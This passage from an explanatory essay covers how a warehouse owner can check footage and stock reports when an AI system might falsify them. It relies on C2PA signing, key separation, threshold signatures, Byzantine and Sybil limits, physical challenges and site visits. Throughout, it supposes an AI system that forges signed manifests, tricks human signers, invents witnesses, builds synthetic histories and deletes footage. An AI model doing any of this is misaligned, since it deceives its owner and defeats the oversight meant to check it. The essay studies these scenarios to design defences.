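If compiler A really corresponds to source code S, then A and B, the compiler that T builds from S, translate S in the same way. C, which B builds from S, should therefore be identical to A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, C and A will differ. T can have faults of its own, as long as they do not affect this test or reproduce the same hidden rules. The compilers must also produce the same output every time they get the same input. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

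The owner could apply the same idea to badges by checking a file with two independently written validators. In Wheeler's test, a single different bit can be a warning. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA validators that have not been tampered with sometimes disagree, so conflicting results may only reflect different readings of the standard. Stricter rules for validators would therefore also make tampering easier to detect.

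Neither test covers the rest of the computer. Even if the validator is compiled correctly, the operating system can draw a green tick over its red cross.

### Checking files on a second device

A more practical answer is to check the file on a device that the AI system does not run, such as the owner's phone. Phones suit this purpose fairly well. Young and colleagues note that both Android and iOS protect programs from each other and can detect whether somebody has unlocked the operating system. But the phone needs more than a link to the dashboard, which would only show her the same badge on a smaller screen. It must receive:

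- **The original file, with its manifest.** A screenshot or recompressed copy no longer matches the hard binding.
- **A validator and trust list from another source.** If the warehouse system supplies the app, it can supply a false one.
- **Current revocation data, over a separate connection.** On the warehouse's network, the system could block the query, and a validator that treats the check as optional would continue without it.
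- **The identity of the expected camera.** The owner should get a list of cameras, their certificates and their locations from the installer. Otherwise a valid clip from aisle 3 can pass for one from aisle 7.
- **Evidence of the date that the system cannot replace.** This could be a hash that reached her phone on the day of the recording.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 possible combinations of results from credential, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them required the original file, because its exact hash had to match the one in a valid manifest.

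A QR code on the dashboard cannot deliver that file because it holds at most 2,953 bytes. That is enough for a hash or a link, but a five-megabyte photograph would need about 1,700 codes. A direct connection between the phone and the camera is best. If the file has to pass through the AI system, the phone can still detect changes to the signed data, but the system can withhold the file or send a different file with a valid signature.

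The owner should also look at the picture on the phone, with any enhancement switched off. If she uses the phone only to validate the file and then returns to the dashboard, it can still show her different pixels. Comparing the two screens side by side may expose the change, although a single altered digit is easy to miss.

C2PA warns that a malicious file may exploit a flaw in the software that reads it and take control of the phone. Because the AI system supplies the file, it could attack the phone in this way when the user checks the file. C2PA recommends using software written in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and updating it promptly. An AI assistant with access to the phone's screen would create another vulnerability, particularly if it came from the same supplier as the AI system.

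A second device also does not correct a validator's mistakes. If the phone and the dashboard use the same software library, they may both accept a revoked certificate. For forensic work, C2PA's interface guidance recommends a standalone tool that shows all the signature and trust signal details. An expert could use it to see why a file passed, but few warehouse owners would use it daily.

The phone could automatically fetch a few randomly chosen clips each night, check them and send an alert if one fails. But the owner might not notice if the checks stopped, just as the bank's customers did not react to the missing picture. So the phone should also show her each morning how many clips it has checked and when it last reached the cameras.

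## Keeping keys, sensors and screens outside the AI system

A phone that fetches and checks clips every night is useful because the AI system doesn't run it. The owner can apply the same principle to the whole channel, so that no single system produces, certifies and displays the same evidence. Accountants call this separation of duties. For example, a clerk who orders goods isn't allowed to approve the invoice too, so a fraudulent order succeeds only if a second person helps or is careless.

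In the warehouse, the AI system could still watch the footage and direct the forklifts. The installer would control the cameras' firmware and signing keys. The cameras would send a copy of each signed clip straight to storage that the owner rents, and she would view the clips on her phone. If the system has to steer some cameras, a few fixed ones could stay outside its control. The system could still have a forklift place a screen in front of a fixed camera, but it could not delete the clip of the forklift approaching.

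Software suppliers already have a standard of this kind, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA's Build track grades records of how a program was built. At level 1 the record exists but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2 a hosted platform, rather than the developer, generates and signs the record. At level 3 the platform also keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps that the developer defines. Under the equivalent of level 3, an AI agent may request a signature but cannot run its own code where the key is.

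SLSA level 2 is meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could be fired. An AI agent has no job to lose, so the technical barrier at level 3 matters more.

### Microsoft's two routes to high confidence

The Microsoft study by Young and colleagues, which found high confidence in 20 of 60 combinations of check results, assumes a well-separated design of this sort. A company generates a picture and signs it in a high-security cloud service. It also adds a watermark and keeps databases of manifests, watermark identifiers and fingerprints. The 20 combinations reach high confidence by two routes:

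- In 16 of them, the file still has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the file matches the manifest's hash. The watermark and fingerprint results then make no difference.
- In the other four, the manifest is missing or doesn't match the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does.

This does not mean that a third of all files would pass, because the 60 combinations are not equally likely. According to the study, most files will likely have no usable manifest, watermark or fingerprint until content credentials become more common. The watermark route also does not cover recompressed copies.

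Young and colleagues allow no such route for fingerprints. Even when a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, they rate the result as a possible match that a person should review. This seems too strict, because they attribute the high confidence to the cryptographic hash, and a hash match is equally strong however the software found the manifest.

High confidence means that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the company's statements about it. The study treats those statements as accurate only where Microsoft both generates and signs the media online.

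### When an AI agent administers the signing service

Data centres protect signing services with many layers of security. Young and colleagues say the most important layer is administrators who "are motivated and can be trusted" to run the service properly.

If an AI agent takes over the administrators' work, a validator will still report high confidence in the same 20 combinations. All of them depend on a valid manifest, and the agent controls the service that signs it. The agent could replace the claim generator, have the service sign a false manifest, and store a copy under the picture's watermark identifier. The signature check and the watermark lookup would then both confirm the false manifest. Combining credentials with watermarks makes forgery harder for outsiders, but it adds little protection against an administrator who controls both.

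A recent theft shows how much power an administrator's permissions can carry. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), they tricked an employee into running malicious code during a fake job interview. They then used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' computers. On one of these, they found a permission to deploy containers (packaged programs) on the company's systems.

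Nine days later the attackers deployed a container and ran a script that launched the theft. According to Binance's preliminary findings, they got into its wallet-signing service and had it authorise their own program to control part of a wallet. That kind of authorisation does not expose the wallet's private key. The FBI blamed North Korea, so people carried out the theft, using the AI tool as a route. But an AI agent that administers a signing service may hold the kind of deployment permission the attackers used from its first day.

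The service's owner can divide the administrator's powers. For example, the agent could restart servers and read error logs, but two people would have to approve any change to the signing software, its rules or the list of who may deploy programs. Binance has expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). That may help, provided the detector cannot deploy programs to the signing service.

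### Phones, PCs and keys that nobody can copy

Signing on a local device is usually less secure than signing in the cloud, because a PC's owner normally administers it too and can replace the claim generator. An AI agent can do the same if the owner gives it administrator rights so it can install updates.

A secure chip stops an intruder from copying the key but, as in a camera, it signs any hash it receives. An unauthorised program could therefore use the key without copying it, and Young and colleagues describe the available protections against this as "very limited".

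One proposal is to move the claim generator into a protected part of the computer, where it would gather some facts itself, write the manifest and sign it. But if it accepts any picture from any program, it will still sign false pictures. To prevent this on a PC, developers might need secure connections from the sensors, a fixed list of programs allowed to request signatures, and a ban on statements supplied by users. The ban would also stop photographers from adding honest captions.

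Phones are easier to secure because they protect programs from each other and even from the phone's owner, and they support remote attestation. An AI agent installed as an ordinary app cannot rewrite the camera app, but if it has permission to operate the screen, it may be able to open the camera app and press the shutter. The maker of the operating system has powers that the phone's owner lacks, so an AI system built into the operating system could have much more power than an app.

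Microsoft sells cloud services, so it benefits from the conclusion that the cloud is safer. Its argument about administrators is sound, but it applies equally to the cloud. A signing service run by an AI agent may be no safer than a PC run by the same agent.

### A person, a service or several holders

The simplest way to keep the key from the AI system is to give it to a person, on a device that signs only when she presses a button. This does not scale to routine footage, because approving a day's 57,600 clips at ten seconds each would take 160 hours. She could instead sign one root hash of the day's clips each night, but her signature would show only that the clips existed, not that she had watched them. Personal approval is better suited to rare documents, such as a yearly stock certificate for the insurer.

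A separate service with fixed rules can sign the clips. It might accept requests only directly from cameras 1 to 40, sign at most one clip a minute from each, and refuse everything except assertions about capture. The AI system then could not get a stock report or a generated picture signed by asking for it. C2PA also advises against using one signing key for several purposes or tools, since separate keys limit the damage if somebody misuses one. The rules help only if the AI system cannot change them, and they cannot detect a screen in front of a lens.

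Threshold signing divides the power to sign among n holders, any k of whom must cooperate. A small example with three holders shows how two can be enough while one is not. Let the private key be a number s, and choose a random number a. The holders receive the shares

s + a, s + 2a and s + 3a.

The first two holders can recover the key, because

2 · (s + a) − (s + 2a) = s,

and the other pairs can do so with similar sums. A single share reveals nothing about s, since a could be anything. (Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this strictly true.) In threshold signing the holders don't even put the key together. Each computes part of the signature from a share, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. This suits C2PA, whose manifests have room for only one claim signature, but it also means that a reader cannot tell from the signature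 how many holders took part.

### How 2-of-3 signing fails

Suppose that the shelves are empty, and that each of three holders has a 10% chance of signing a picture of full ones, through deception, misuse or error. If the holders are independent and any two must sign, the chance that the picture gets a signature is

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The likelihood ratio, calculated as in the earlier example of a signed picture of aisle 7, rises from about 10 to 34.

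If the AI system runs two of the holders, perhaps as two agents with different names, both sign whenever the system decides to deceive. The chance is then 10% again, even if the third holder refuses to sign.

The scheme also fails if the AI system runs only one holder but prepares what the other two see. Whenever it decides to deceive, it can show both people a harmless picture and send their signing devices the hash of another. If this always works, the chance is

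0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1² = 10.9%,

where the second term covers the cases in which both people make a mistake without the system's help.

| Arrangement | Chance of a signature on the false picture | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 9.9 |
| Three independent holders, two must sign | 2.8% | 34 |
| AI system runs two of the three | 10% | 9.9 |
| AI system runs one and controls what the other two see | 10.9% | 9.1 |

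The numbers are invented, but the failure in the last row has happened, with human attackers instead of an AI system. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion from a wallet that required at least three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers compromised a developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. They then changed the page's code in a way that affected only Bybit. When one of Bybit's signers approved a routine transfer, the code sent a different operation to the signing device, then restored the original details before passing the request to the next signer. The signers had unknowingly approved an operation that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

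The signers' devices might have revealed the switch, but only as long strings of code that few people can read. Rivas and colleagues assume that the web page showed the intended transfer throughout. Requiring five signatures instead of three would probably not have helped if all five people had relied on that page. Automated monitoring may not help either. Vanunu, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, points out that when an attacker gains privileged access through deception, the transactions can look normal to AI models searching for unusual patterns.

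Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers recalculate the transaction's hash on a separate, secure workstation and compare it byte by byte with the hash on the signing device. Rivas and colleagues suggest readable displays on the devices and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies.

In the warehouse, a matching hash does not show that a clip is genuine if the AI system supplied the same false file to both machines. Each approver should get the clip directly from the camera or the owner's storage, and open it on a device that also shows the assertions awaiting signature. If the approvers can't see the assertions, all three could carefully check a genuine clip of aisle 3 and still sign it as a clip of aisle 7. They also need something to compare the clip with, such as a delivery record that the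 AI system did not write.

### Publisher signatures through an AI intermediary

Separation works particularly well when the evidence comes from outside the system. Suppose the owner hires an inspector to count her crates, sign a PDF report and send it through the warehouse system. If the system changes the count, the inspector's signature no longer matches the report, and the system can't make a new one without the inspector's key.

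An AI assistant that delivers a news agency's signed report to a reader cannot alter the report undetected as long as the reader has the agency's public key from another source and checks the signature with software that the assistant does not control. If the assistant supplies the key, it can substitute its own and use it to sign an altered report.

Readers can get publishers' keys in several ways. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes the International Press Telecommunications Council's list of verified news publishers with C2PA-compatible certificates. A reader can also download a certificate from the publisher's own website, or keep trusted certificates in a validator's private address book. C2PA suggests checking a certificate's hash or another unique identifier, not just the name, because a forger might obtain a certificate in the same name from a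 different authority.

The publisher's signature must also cover the version the reader sees. If the assistant crops a signed photograph and then signs the cropped version, the publisher's manifest remains in the history, and a reader may assume the publisher approved the crop. C2PA advises organisations to make the brand's signature the last one over the whole content.

An assistant usually summarises a report instead of passing it on, and no publisher has signed the summary. The assistant can leave out a correction, choose an older report, or put a false sentence beside a genuine quotation. Young and colleagues wrote in January that C2PA credentials for text work only in formats that can hold them, such as PDF and Office documents, so a paragraph copied into a chat window loses its credential. The reader has to ask for the original file, and if the assistant refuses to hand it over, she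 has a reason to get it elsewhere.

### Costs in speed, privacy and access

More key holders can make signing slower or less dependable. If each of three people is available 90% of the time, all three are available 72.9% of the time, but at least two are available 97.2% of the time. A 2-of-3 scheme is therefore more dependable than one person with one key, as long as waiting is acceptable. It isn't acceptable for a fire alarm. The camera could sign its clips at once, and people could later add their approval to the few that matter in a dispute.

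An outside certifier learns something about the signer, which reduces the signer's privacy. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that the authority that issued a C2PA certificate can always recognise it, even if it is a single-use certificate like the Pixel 10's. In one example, a photographer who documents human rights abuses wants to prove a connection to a news agency without revealing their name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government might force it to.

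Paquin built two prototypes for such cases. One uses a type of signature that reveals only selected facts about the signer, but adopting it would require changing the standard. The other replaces the identifying parts of an ordinary credential with a zero-knowledge proof that the signature and certificate were valid, but current validators can't read the result. This anonymity may suit a photographer in danger, but the warehouse owner needs to know which camera signed.

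The host of a remote manifest can track a reader who fetches it directly, so C2PA suggests fetching it through a trusted server that hides the reader's address. The server's operator can see what she is viewing, so the operator should not be the supplier of the AI system she is trying to check.

The well-protected cloud service is also unavailable to many people who need it. Young and colleagues acknowledge that online signing is neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations, and call for secure devices that work where the internet is intermittent. They also recommend that public validation tools consider showing only high-confidence results. These tools might then show nothing for an honest video of an atrocity if the witness had a cheap phone and no connection. To address this, they propose letting journalists and investigators see the weaker signals as well, as one part of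 a longer examination.

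## Corroboration by independent witnesses and sensors

An investigator with a genuine but uncertified video looks for a second video or a witness to compare it with. The warehouse owner can check her stock reports the same way, by asking a neighbour to count the crates, reading the delivery firm's records, or putting her own camera across the road. Agreement between these sources and the dashboard is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed with it. Agreement among forty copies of one photograph is not evidence of what is on the shelves, because the copies would match regardless.

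### How much unanimous cameras can prove

Suppose that k cameras watch aisle 7, and that each gives a wrong report with probability p for reasons of its own, such as a dirty lens. With probability c, a single cause, such as a fault in the shared recorder, makes all of them report full shelves. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. If the shelves are empty, the chance that every camera reports full ones is

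c + (1 − c) · p^k.

With p = 5% and c = 1%, this is about 6% for one camera, 1.25% for two and 1% for five. Adding cameras shrinks the term p^k but not c, so the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1/c, or 100, even if the cameras always agreed when the shelves were full.

Real cameras also make mistakes when the shelves are full, so a large group should rarely be unanimous. If each camera then wrongly reports empty shelves 5% of the time, the evidence from unanimous cameras peaks and then gets weaker:

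| Cameras, all reporting full shelves | Chance if the shelves are empty | Chance if they are full | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 95.1% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 90.3% | 72 |
| 3 | 1.01% | 85.9% | 85 |
| 5 | 1.00% | 77.6% | 78 |
| 40 | 1.00% | 13.7% | 14 |

If forty cameras make errors independently, about two of them should disagree with the rest by mistake. Agreement among all forty is therefore weaker evidence than one camera's recording, because it suggests a shared failure. Two conflicting recordings would reassure the owner, since a shared failure of this kind produces none, but a deceptive system can fake them.

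Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. A badly run line-up, such as one where the suspect stands out, biases every witness in the same direction. If 1% of line-ups are biased this way and the suspect was 50% likely to be guilty beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same idea in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted for a death sentence.

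The 1% in these examples is assumed and is probably too low for the warehouse. All the cameras there send their footage through one AI system, so c includes the chance that this system deceives, is misused or makes a mistake. If that chance is 10%, the ratio can be at most 10.

Adding one source that fails for different reasons than the cameras helps more than adding another forty cameras. Suppose a neighbour who has no contact with the system miscounts 5% of the time. The neighbour's report of full shelves has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, which multiplies the ratio from the cameras. If the cameras' ratio is 10, the combined ratio is 190, even though the neighbour is no more accurate than a single camera.

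Detailed reports also help. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) explains that two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story reinforce each other because, if both were lying, they would be unlikely to invent the same one. In the warehouse, two people who each miscount 5% of the time are both wrong once in 400 counts. If their errors spread evenly over 100 possible numbers, they give the same wrong number only once in 40,000. Detail reduces accidental agreement but not c, because two people who copied the number from the dashboard would still match.

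AI systems that check each other can have this problem too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI agents read the same feed. They accepted a rumour more than half of the time when they decided by majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half. The paper suggests that agents record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections they added themselves, so that later agents can tell a repeated interpretation from a new observation.

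### The Byzantine bound

Suppose the warehouse system reports its stock to both the owner and the insurer. It reports to the owner that the shelves are full, but the insurer tells her that the system reported them empty. The owner cannot tell whether the system gave them different reports or the insurer is lying, because she would receive the same messages either way.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked when honest parties can reach agreement despite such lies. In their example, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. With three parties and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee both conditions.

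Four parties can cope with one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three reports. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

For f traitors, the number of parties n must satisfy

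n ≥ 3f + 1.

The proof reduces larger groups to the case of three parties, one of them a traitor. If some procedure let 3f parties cope with f traitors, each of three parties could play the roles of a third of the larger group. A single traitor would then control f roles, so the procedure would let three parties cope with one traitor, which is impossible. By this bound, 40 devices can tolerate 13 traitors, but 39 can tolerate only 12.

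The bound applies to parties that must agree with one another. If the owner reads every sensor directly and only wants to know whether the shelves are full, an honest majority (2f + 1 sensors in total) is enough. This is another reason to get the files straight from the cameras.

Signatures help even more. If the system sends the insurer a signed message that reads "empty" and the owner one that reads "full", the two can expose it by comparing messages. Signatures let three parties cope with one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works for any number of traitors. The procedure requires that nobody can forge a loyal party's signature, so it fails if the AI system can have messages signed in the insurer's name.

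Computers can agree on a value that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty input device supplies a meaningless value, their procedures guarantee only that all the computers use the same meaningless value. They recommend several separate input devices for important values. They also show that nothing can be guaranteed when traitors relay every message between two loyal parties. In the warehouse, the system could fail to deliver a signed warning from the insurer, although it could not alter it.

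### Invented witnesses

The Byzantine bound limits the share of parties who can be traitors, so the owner can apply it only if she knows how many distinct parties there are. If every message reaches her through the warehouse system, a single AI system may be writing as the neighbour, the driver and the insurer's surveyor.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) analyses this problem in computer networks. A party with no direct physical knowledge of the others sees only identities, such as names or public keys, and one participant can create many identities. Douceur considers three ways to check whether identities belong to different participants: relying on a trusted authority, testing the identities directly, or accepting the word of others.

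A test of whether witnesses are separate has to demand something that one participant could not do alone. For example, the owner could send each supposed witness a puzzle that takes a typical computer a minute to solve. The owner must send all the puzzles at once, because otherwise one computer could solve them in turn and answer for any number of witnesses. Even then, a participant with 1,000 times the computing power of a typical computer could answer for 1,000 witnesses. An AI system in a data centre has far more computing power than a neighbour's laptop, so the owner would learn little from this test in the warehouse.

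Relying on existing witnesses to vouch for new ones is no safer. If the owner trusts any new witness that three existing ones vouch for, a system that has already created three false witnesses can add any number of others.

Douceur concludes that large networks need some central authority to establish participants' identities. The certificate authorities on C2PA's trust list partly fill this role for cameras, because an AI system cannot invent a certified camera. But it may be able to buy 100 of them. The certificates would establish that there are 100 cameras, but one AI system could still control what all of them record. Direct physical knowledge is more useful here. The owner can meet the neighbour once, exchange telephone numbers and agree on a password that never passes through the warehouse's network.

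### Viewpoints, shadows, mains hum and satellites

A real event leaves several traces, and physics limits how those traces can differ. When two cameras film the same forklift from different sides, their lines of sight to it must cross where the forklift is. If the lines miss by a metre, one of the pictures may be false, or someone may have recorded a camera's position wrongly.

Outdoor shadows work like a sundial. The height of the sun above the horizon follows from

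tan(elevation) = height of the object / length of its shadow.

If a three-metre post casts a three-metre shadow, the sun is 45° above the horizon. Astronomical tables give the times when the sun is at that height at a given place, and the shadow's direction distinguishes morning from afternoon. This method could check the claimed time of a clip from the loading yard, but not one from aisle 7.

Sound recordings may contain the hum of the electricity supply. In continental Europe the current alternates about 50 times a second, but the rate drifts slightly as supply and demand change. An analyst can help date a recording by comparing the drift in its hum with a log of the grid's frequency. The comparison gives little information about where the recording was made, because the drift is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid.

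Satellite images can show whether lorries came to the yard, but not what is under the roof. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, note that satellites likewise cannot see into the vaults where nuclear warheads are stored.

These checks work best against a forger who makes each picture separately without making sure they match. They are much weaker against software that produces every view from one three-dimensional model, because it computes the lines of sight and shadows from the same objects and sun. The warehouse system could build such a model from the floor plan, camera positions and months of footage it already has. It could also measure today's mains hum and add it to a false recording.

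As generators improve, checking the AI system's material for internal consistency will become less informative. Comparing it with records outside the system's control should hold up better. For example, a system that fabricates footage of a lorry arriving can calculate the right shadow, but it cannot add the lorry to a satellite company's archive or to the view of the owner's camera across the road.

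### Challenges chosen by the owner

A forger has less time to prepare if the owner decides at the last moment what the camera must show. The owner could make up a four-digit code and ask a worker to hold it up in aisle 7, or choose a crate and ask to see its underside. A system that can only replay old footage is unlikely to have a clip with the right code.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes such requests for checking that AI chips under US export controls are still in the data centres they were sold to. An auditor would watch a live video and direct the staff to particular racks without warning. The paper rates these video tours as moderately effective, because software could replace the live picture with a synthetic one, and visits in person as highly effective. It also recommends placing each fixed camera in view of another, so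 that tampering with one shows up on the other. In the warehouse, that would help against a person tampering with a camera by hand, but much less against a system that controls the video from both.

The available measurements mostly concern faces in video calls. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested requests for random gestures in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some using software that replaced the person's face in real time. The attack needed only one public photograph and a consumer graphics card. The delay before the requested gesture appeared gave an AUC of 0.732, meaning that it would identify the false session in a random pair of one genuine and one false session about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some gestures helped little or not at all.

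Repeating a challenge can make a forgery easier to detect. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) analyses how eyes respond to challenges on a screen. If the forger's software adds a delay of 25 milliseconds, the AUC rises from 0.717 with one round to 0.966 with ten. If it adds no delay, further rounds bring no benefit. The calculation assumes that the delay varies independently from round to round. According to the paper, real software may be consistently fast, in which case the errors average out less well. Extra rounds then add less corroboration, as do extra cameras connected to the same recorder.

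Passively observing the eyes works about as well. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), software that tracked where people looked during a call distinguished real from fake faces with 82.5% accuracy. If it mislabels real and fake faces at the same rate, a "real" result has a likelihood ratio of only 4.7. The researchers warn that it may wrongly flag people with a squint or social differences that affect their gaze.

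Timing is even less useful in a large building, because a generator has more time to draw the scene while a worker walks there with the code. Walking to aisle 7, for example, might take 20 seconds.

### Challenges that software cannot easily answer

Tobisch and colleagues avoid this problem with a challenge whose answer depends on the physical arrangement of a whole room. They installed 20 small metal mirrors on motors in a steel container with empty drums, and sent radio waves from one antenna to another. The waves bounce off the mirrors, the walls and the drums, so the received signal depends on where everything is. The procedure is as follows:

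1. An inspector visits once, installs the equipment and seals the room.
2. The inspector sets the mirrors to many random positions, records the signal for each and keeps the list secret.
3. From then on, the inspector sends the room's operator mirror positions from the list, each used only once, and compares the answers with the recorded signals.

Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the signal detectably. The mirrors have at least 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations that differ enough to matter, and each measurement takes 0.4 seconds, so the operator cannot record them all. The operator could instead train a neural network to predict the answers. The researchers' best network, trained on a million examples, failed when the room had 16 to 20 mirrors. They estimate it would succeed against 20 mirrors with about 11 million examples, which would take roughly eight weeks to collect.

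Eight weeks is a short time for an AI system that runs a building for years, and the estimate extrapolates beyond the tested range. Tobisch and colleagues reply that the inspector can add more mirrors, and that the required number of examples grows with each one. A more basic limit is that forklifts in a working warehouse change the signal all day. The owner could use the method for a sealed store of valuable parts, but only if she checked the contents of the crates on the day she sealed it.

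The inspector can also bring a sensor instead of relying on one in the building. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a detector that the inspector builds and tests with secret laser challenges before taking it to the other side's site.

The simplest challenge is to ask for the object itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials choose chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from another country. If 500 of the warehouse owner's 4,000 crates were missing, a single random request would have a 12.5% chance of naming one of them. After 23 requests, the chance of having named at least one would be

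1 − 0.875^23 ≈ 95%.

Physical delivery of a crate is stronger evidence that it exists than a picture, because an image generator can't produce the object itself. A thief could still send a replica with the right serial number, so someone has to open the crate and inspect the contents.

### How investigators check what they are shown

An investigator who doubts a clip typically looks for its earliest copy, matches buildings and landmarks to maps, compares shadows and weather with the claimed date, and searches for other recordings of the event. ProPublica used some of these methods on the broadcasts about Portland. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints valuable for this kind of manual work.

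A case about AI servers shows how people can stage a warehouse and how independent recordings can expose it. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China in violation of export controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. To deceive the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of nonworking replicas.

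The prosecutors say that one of the men and another broker later prepared some of the same dummies for a government inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this before the inspectors arrived. Neither the company's paperwork nor what the inspectors saw that day would have revealed it.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four conspiracy counts. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a co-founder of Super Micro, which is widely believed to be the manufacturer, pleaded not guilty. The third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

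The evidence was valuable because the people who staged the room with dummies did not control every recording of it. An AI system that ran both the forklifts and the surveillance cameras could have arranged the dummies and deleted any footage that had no copy elsewhere.

### Compositional deepfakes

These methods compare a suspicious item with the records around it, so a forger can try to fabricate those records too. Horvitz (2022), in *On the Horizon*, calls the result a compositional deepfake. It is a coordinated set of false media and staged events, combined with real ones to support a false account of what happened, which Horvitz calls a "synthetic history".

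In the warehouse, a single false picture of aisle 7 might look suspicious on its own. A synthetic history could add a delivery note, a haulier's email confirming it, a worker's complaint about the heavy crates and a short video of the unloading. It could also include false explanations for gaps in the record. Horvitz suggests that a forger might disrupt power, communication or sensors to prevent people from checking, and offer a harmless reason for the disruption. For example, a log entry that reads "Camera offline" at 14:31 is more believable if the log also records a storm.

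Forgers can also plant material in advance. In Horvitz's example, a false claim linking US-funded laboratories in Ukraine to biological weapons appeared in an obscure place on YouTube in November 2021. When Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence simultaneously referred to the claim as a finding "from last year". An investigator looking for the earliest copy would have found one that predated the invasion.

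An outside time-stamp gives no protection here, because the planted file did exist at the stamped time. A system could stamp 1,000 incompatible stories in January and in June reveal only the one that fits. The stamp is convincing only if the owner does not know about the other 999. If the contract requires every record to go into one log with outside witnesses, she can at least see that there are 1,000 entries.

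Horvitz also imagines software that searches for the most persuasive false explanation of a set of events, monitors how people react and revises its plan. The forecast included no measurements. The individual abilities are much less speculative in late 2026, when AI agents can write documents, generate video and carry out long tasks. It is less clear how well these abilities would work together against a careful investigator.

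A longer story also gives an investigator more to check. The haulier has its own records, the worker has colleagues, and the storm either crossed the region or did not. Suppose a false account touches ten records outside the system's control, and each has an independent 20% chance of contradicting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A careful forger keeps the false story short or limits it to facts that nobody else records. The owner should decide for herself what to check, because if a system that is forging evidence suggests sources, it will suggest the ones it has prepared.

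### People and site visits as the last guarantee

When every digital record is open to doubt, one fallback is to send a person to look. Software cannot change what they see if they aren't wearing electronic glasses, and they can open a crate to check its contents. But people make mistakes, visits cost money, and AI systems can influence witnesses.

Eyewitness error rates can be high. Gunn and colleagues use an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to identify the culprit in a line-up. Participants failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time when he or she was present, and 80% still picked somebody when the culprit was absent. If those 80% picked at random among six people, each innocent person had a 13% chance of being chosen, so an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 4 (0.52/0.13). These figures are not an estimate of the neighbour's reliability,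 because counting crates in good light is much easier than remembering a stranger's face.

Inspections can also be staged. In the server case, one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that, according to prosecutors, an auditor who should have been at another inspection was elsewhere, entertaining himself. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials against a list sent in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. For the warehouse, that means opening and weighing crates from the back of the shelf, since full crates at the front can hide empty space.

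Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. A visitor who counts the crates in aisle 7 correctly will not notice crates leaving from aisle 12. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say that this contributed to its failure to discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The Agency then began considering a much wider range of information about each country.

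Because visits are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky cases and use cheaper checks to decide where to go. The owner can make a few visits go further by choosing the days at random. If the neighbour visits on any given day with a chance of 1 in 30, a theft that leaves the shelves empty for 30 days escapes every visit with probability

(29/30)^30 ≈ 36%.

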